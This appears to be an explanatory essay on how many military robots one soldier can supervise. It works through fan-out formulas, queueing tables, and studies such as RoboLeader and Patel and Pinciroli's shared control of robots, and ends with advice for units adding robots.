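A supervisor who gives a robot one minute in every eleven has ten minutes left over. A soldier could spend them watching windows and rooftops, which would make the squad safer. But armies are short of people, so the spare minutes are also a reason to give the soldier more robots or to reassign the comrade who stood guard. In the U.S. Army's *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units*, Colonel Scott Shaw, who directed the development of maneuver capabilities at Fort Moore, said the Army sometimes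 uses two soldiers for one robot and is working toward one soldier controlling many.

*Air–Ground Teamed Autonomy*, the George H.W. Bush Combat Development Complex's description of a Texas research program, lists "higher robot-to-operator ratios" and moving people further from danger among its aims. These aims can conflict when the operator is close to the danger. The soldier in the example can look at the street about 91 percent of the time with one robot, but at most 55 percent with five. With eleven, the soldier never looks up from the display and again needs a guard, like someone driving a single robot by hand.

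More robots may still make other people safer. A squad that sends four robots down a street instead of one could learn more about it before anybody walks there. But the supervisor takes on extra risk, which a unit can easily overlook if it counts only the robots. It can overlook the supervisor's other duties even more easily, because they don't change the ratio of robots to operators. A soldier who has to answer the radio as well as check a robot has less time to watch the rooftops.

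### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich estimate fan-out, the number of robots one person can look after, from neglect tolerance and interaction time:

fan-out = neglect tolerance / interaction time + 1

With a neglect tolerance of 10 minutes and an interaction time of 1 minute, the formula gives 10/1 + 1 = 11 robots per supervisor. After spending a minute on one robot, the supervisor has 10 minutes before it needs attention again, which is enough time to give ten other robots a minute each.

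For this to work, each robot must need attention just as the supervisor finishes with the one before, and switching between robots must take no time. Wright and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people's situation awareness fell and their responses slowed as they managed more robots. An interaction time measured with one robot is therefore probably too short to use when planning for a team of ten.

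The formula also assumes that the supervisor does nothing but look after robots. In the example, each robot takes up one-eleventh of a person's time, so a soldier who can spare a quarter of their time can look after two robots (11 ÷ 4 = 2.75, rounded down). Two is a more useful figure than 11 for occasional checking, because the supervisor has other work to do.

### Robots that have to wait

Mary Cummings and colleagues, who studied people supervising several drones, corrected the formula for the time that a vehicle spends waiting for attention:

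fan-out = neglect tolerance / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each robot in the example waits 1.5 minutes whenever it needs something, the result is 10/(1 + 1.5) + 1 = 5.

A robot may have to wait while the supervisor helps another. The table gives the results for a simple queue in which each robot works alone for an average of 10 minutes before needing help, and helping it takes an average of 1 minute. Both times follow an exponential distribution, so they vary widely. In this queue, the supervisor notices immediately when a robot needs help, helps robots in the order they need it and has no other work.

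| Robots | Supervisor's time spent on robots | Chance that the supervisor is busy when a robot needs help | Average wait | Share of time each robot is working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0% | 0 s | 91% |
| 3 | 27% | 18% | 12 s | 89% |
| 5 | 44% | 35% | 28 s | 87% |
| 8 | 66% | 59% | 65 s | 83% |
| 11 | 84% | 79% | 129 s | 76% |

With 11 robots, the supervisor is idle 16 percent of the time, yet each robot waits more than two minutes on average. This happens because sometimes several robots need help at once and sometimes none does, and the supervisor can't use the idle time to help robots in advance.

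A robot can also wait because nobody has noticed that it needs help. If it sends no alert and the supervisor checks it every three minutes, it waits an average of 1.5 minutes before the supervisor notices. This delay occurs even with a single robot, and any time in the queue adds to it.

The corrected formula is a cautious rule of thumb because it counts each minute a robot waits as a minute of the supervisor's time, even though the supervisor can do other things during the wait. A team whose robots can stand idle without harm could reasonably go above five robots. If a stationary robot is likely to attract enemy fire, the team should probably stay below five. Waiting time also grows with the number of robots, so a team can't measure it with two robots and use the result to plan for eight.

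When robots wait a long time, shortening each interaction does little to increase the number one person can check. Suppose a better display cuts the interaction time from 60 seconds to 20. Under the original formula, the number of robots would rise from 11 to 31, but with 1.5 minutes of waiting included, it would rise only from 5 to 6. Alerts that cut the wait to 30 seconds would raise it from 5 to 7, even with the old display.

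A person who can send out several robots may not be able to help them all when they run into trouble. At Fort Knox, a single operator sent out four vehicles, and Tom's Hardware reports that the testers considered such groups ready to carry food and ammunition. One instruction may be enough to dispatch a group, but if all four vehicles got stuck, the operator would have to help them one at a time.

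### Guarding a convoy with RoboLeader

One way to reduce the work per robot is to have the supervisor deal with a single program that directs the whole group. The Army Research Laboratory built one such program, RoboLeader. Wright and colleagues tested it with 30 people from the Orlando area, with an average age of about 25. Each commanded a simulated convoy of their own crewed vehicle, a ground robot and a drone.

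The participants had to keep the vehicles at set distances and change the route when they learned of fires, roadblocks or threats. They also had to guard their own vehicle by watching cameras that showed all sides of it, plus the ground robot's forward camera, and clicking on armed civilians and vehicles. Unarmed civilians and friendly soldiers made these targets harder to spot.

Each participant completed three missions of roughly 25 to 40 minutes, one in each version of the task. In the manual version, they did everything themselves. In the partly automated version, RoboLeader kept the vehicles at the right distances. In the most automated version, it also proposed route changes, which they could accept or reject.

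| | Manual | Spacing automated | Spacing and route proposals automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats found | 54.6% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| False reports of threats | 2.43 | 3.23 | 2.40 |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 70.7% | 76.0% | 76.7% |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 69.1 | 55.2 | 47.5 |

Both forms of help let people find significantly more threats. Eye tracking showed that participants looked at the camera views more often and for longer when RoboLeader was helping, which suggests that they found more threats because they could use the attention saved on the convoy to watch their surroundings. The number of vehicles was fixed at three, so participants could not use that attention to supervise a fourth. The experiment shows that autonomy can improve security when a unit does not change the supervisor's other duties.

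Automating the route proposals as well significantly reduced workload further, but people did not find more threats. They still missed more than a third of those near the route, so a lower workload rating alone is a poor basis for giving a commander another robot.

Situation awareness did not differ significantly among the three versions, although the researchers paused each mission only five times to test it. In the manual version, however, participants who did well on a test of spatial orientation answered 84.0 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 57.4 percent for the others. With RoboLeader, the weaker group scored nearly as well as the stronger group, whose scores did not improve. People who often played action video games also scored higher overall. A unit that assigns everyone the same number of robots will probably give some people too many.

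The participants watched their surroundings on camera feeds beside the convoy map, so checking a robot probably reduced their security less than it would reduce that of a soldier on foot.

### Sharing robots between two people

A second supervisor can shorten the queue, especially if both can help any robot. In the simple queue, each robot waits 28 seconds on average when one supervisor has five robots. If two supervisors share all ten of their robots, the average wait falls to about 10 seconds, because one can help while the other is busy. This assumes that both know the state of all ten robots and never try to help the same one at the same time.

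*Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel and Pinciroli, 2019) studied a similar choice with real robots. Twenty-eight students worked in 14 pairs, and each pair supervised eight small robots that had to push two objects into place. The students used tablets that showed a camera view of the robots and objects, with virtual copies on top. Dragging an object's copy made a group of robots move the real object to the matching spot, while dragging a robot's copy moved only that robot.

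In one version, the pair had fixed roles. One student moved the objects to roughly the right area, leaving the details to the software, and the other steered individual robots to put the objects exactly in place. In the other version, both students could use both kinds of control and divide the work as they liked. Every pair tried both versions in random order.

The student who moved the objects gave significantly fewer commands than the partner when roles were fixed, but not when the pairs divided the work themselves. Nearly all the students who had moved the objects found it more mentally demanding to divide the work freely, but they were also more engaged. Their partners found the two versions about equally demanding. Patel and Pinciroli conclude that fixed roles had left the students who moved the objects out of the loop.

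A person with an easy, separate part of the job may therefore be a poor substitute for an overloaded partner. The student who only moved objects had time to help but less reason to follow what the partner's robots were doing. In the free version, students in both positions also tended to rate their partners as more helpful.

The experiment changed the roles and the controls together, so it can't show which mattered more. No one supervised the eight robots alone, and the students had no other work. *A Multi-Operator Mixed-Reality Interface for Multi-Robot Control and Coordination* (2026) describes an arrangement with even more people per robot, in which two people wearing headsets share three simulated robots in an office and a hospital.

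People who share robots can also give them conflicting orders. In Patel and Pinciroli's system, a robot followed the latest command when both students gave one, and the pair had to resolve the conflict by talking. Each tablet showed what the partner was moving, which helped them avoid such conflicts. Two soldiers at opposite ends of a street may not be able to see or hear each other, and one could send a robot back into a ditch the other has just driven it out of.

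### Thirteen soldiers and a simulated formation

An Army Research Laboratory study published on September 30, 2026, comes closer to how a unit might work. According to Military Times, 13 soldiers spent two weeks running a simulated formation of a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft from the Army's program to replace its helicopters, and a shared supply of launched effects, which are small drones released from vehicles or aircraft. People also controlled the enemy forces, so they could adapt.

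The soldiers adapted quickly and found effective ways to coordinate. Their self-rated workload stayed stable as the missions became more complex. The researchers took this as a sign that soldiers could use the autonomous systems without an unsustainable mental burden, at least in the conditions they tested.

This is encouraging for a mixed formation with plenty of people, but a squad can't use it to work out how many robots one soldier can check. There were 13 soldiers for two robotic ground vehicles and some aircraft, and Military Times does not report how they divided the work. The ratings may also have stayed stable because two weeks of practice made up for the harder missions, or because the soldiers stopped doing some tasks when they became busy. To find out, researchers would have to compare the ratings with the number of threats the soldiers missed and how long each vehicle waited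 for help.

People may also behave differently with real robots than with virtual ones. According to *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), studies of one person with one robot have frequently found that people perceive the robot differently in virtual and real settings. The paper compares trust, awareness, workload and strategy between virtual and real teams doing a security task.

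Brewer and colleagues found that soldiers did many tasks by hand in the Army's 2020 exercises with real vehicles at Fort Carson. A person driving one vehicle by hand can't look after several others. The vehicles in the 2026 simulation may have had better software, or the simulation may have left out the problems that made soldiers take over at Fort Carson. Another Army Research Laboratory study, on reconnaissance, still lists trust, communications, shared understanding and mental load as subjects for further research.

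### When somebody has to walk to the robot

Fan-out calculations usually assume that the supervisor can solve every problem from the display. But if a robot is lying on its side or has wire in its tracks, somebody has to go to it. If it is 400 meters away, a soldier walking at 1.5 meters per second takes about four and a half minutes to reach it. If freeing it takes three minutes, the whole job, including the walk back, takes about 12 minutes.

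Suppose that each of five robots needs such a visit once every two hours. The visits take up 30 minutes of every hour. Each robot also needs help from the display for one minute in every eleven, which adds another 27 minutes an hour for all five. That leaves the supervisor three minutes, so five robots are the limit even if none ever has to wait. The original formula, which didn't include visits, allowed 11.

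The other robots also get no help during each visit. If each needs attention at random, after 10 minutes on average, nearly three of the other four will need it by the time the supervisor gets back. The supervisor could carry the display along, but looking at it while crossing rough ground is difficult and could be fatal under fire. The supervisor may also need a guard for the walk, so a single stuck robot could take two people away from their other duties.

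A team can avoid much of this by deciding in advance which failures justify a visit. It could keep robots within a set distance of someone who can reach them, or leave a cheap supply robot where it is until dark. If the robot is carrying a casualty, somebody has to go at once, so the plan should include that person.

### What to settle before adding a robot

Before giving a supervisor another robot, the team should decide who takes over the remaining robots when that supervisor has to drive one by hand, walk to one or take cover. The substitute should check the robots now and then even when all is well, so that they already know what the robots are doing when they take over. The two should also agree on how to announce who is helping which robot. If the substitute is also the supervisor's guard, taking over the robots leaves both people unguarded, so the team needs a third person or fewer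 robots.

The team should then test the new number during its busiest work, when several robots are likely to need help while the supervisor is on the radio. Almost any number would look manageable in averages from a quiet period. The team should record the longest time a robot waited for help, the threats the supervisor missed, and how hard the work felt.

The team also has to find out what each robot does when nobody answers its request for help. It can test this by sending the robot to a place where it needs a decision and withholding the answer. In the simple queue with five robots, about a third of requests for help come while the supervisor is busy with another robot, and a supervisor with other duties will be unavailable more often. A supply robot that pulls off the track and waits loses only time, so it could reasonably join a larger group. A robot that keeps driving toward a road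 crossing is suitable for a larger group only if somebody can watch it at the crossing. A robot carrying a wounded soldier across open ground may have nowhere safe to stop, so it needs a supervisor with no other robots until it arrives.
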